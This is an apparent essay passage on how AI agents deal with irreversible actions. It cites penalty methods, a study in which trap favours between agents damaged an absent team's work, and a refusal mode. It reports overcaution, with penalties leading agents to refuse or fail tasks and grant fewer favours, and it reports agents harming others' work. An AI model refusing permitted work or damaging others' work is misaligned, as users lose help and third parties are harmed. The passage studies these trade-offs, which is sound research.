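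A penalty still lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette if the benefit is large enough, but someone has to decide how heavy the penalty should be. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent never finished its task when the penalty's weight was above 1. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a milder version of this problem among AI agents that do favours for one another. Some of the favours were traps that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of traps that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same seven percentage points. Automatic reports on what an earlier edit had broken seemed to work better, since agents could keep helping in safer ways, but such reports help only with damage that shows up quickly.

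Another alternative to refusing is to request the user's confirmation. POLAR has a mode that does this when it finds no way to undo an action, but Kang and colleagues have verified comparative results only for the mode that refuses.

Medicine already permits irreversible acts under conditions close to safe handover. Before an operation, the patient consents, and the hospital makes sure that staff can treat the likely complications. Publishing can be judged similarly. If a journal prints a mistaken warning, it can publish a correction, and doctors can adjust their prescriptions. But nobody could have kept the people on the Afghan spreadsheet safe once it was public. Safe handover would therefore permit publishing the warning but not the spreadsheet, although neither can be taken back.
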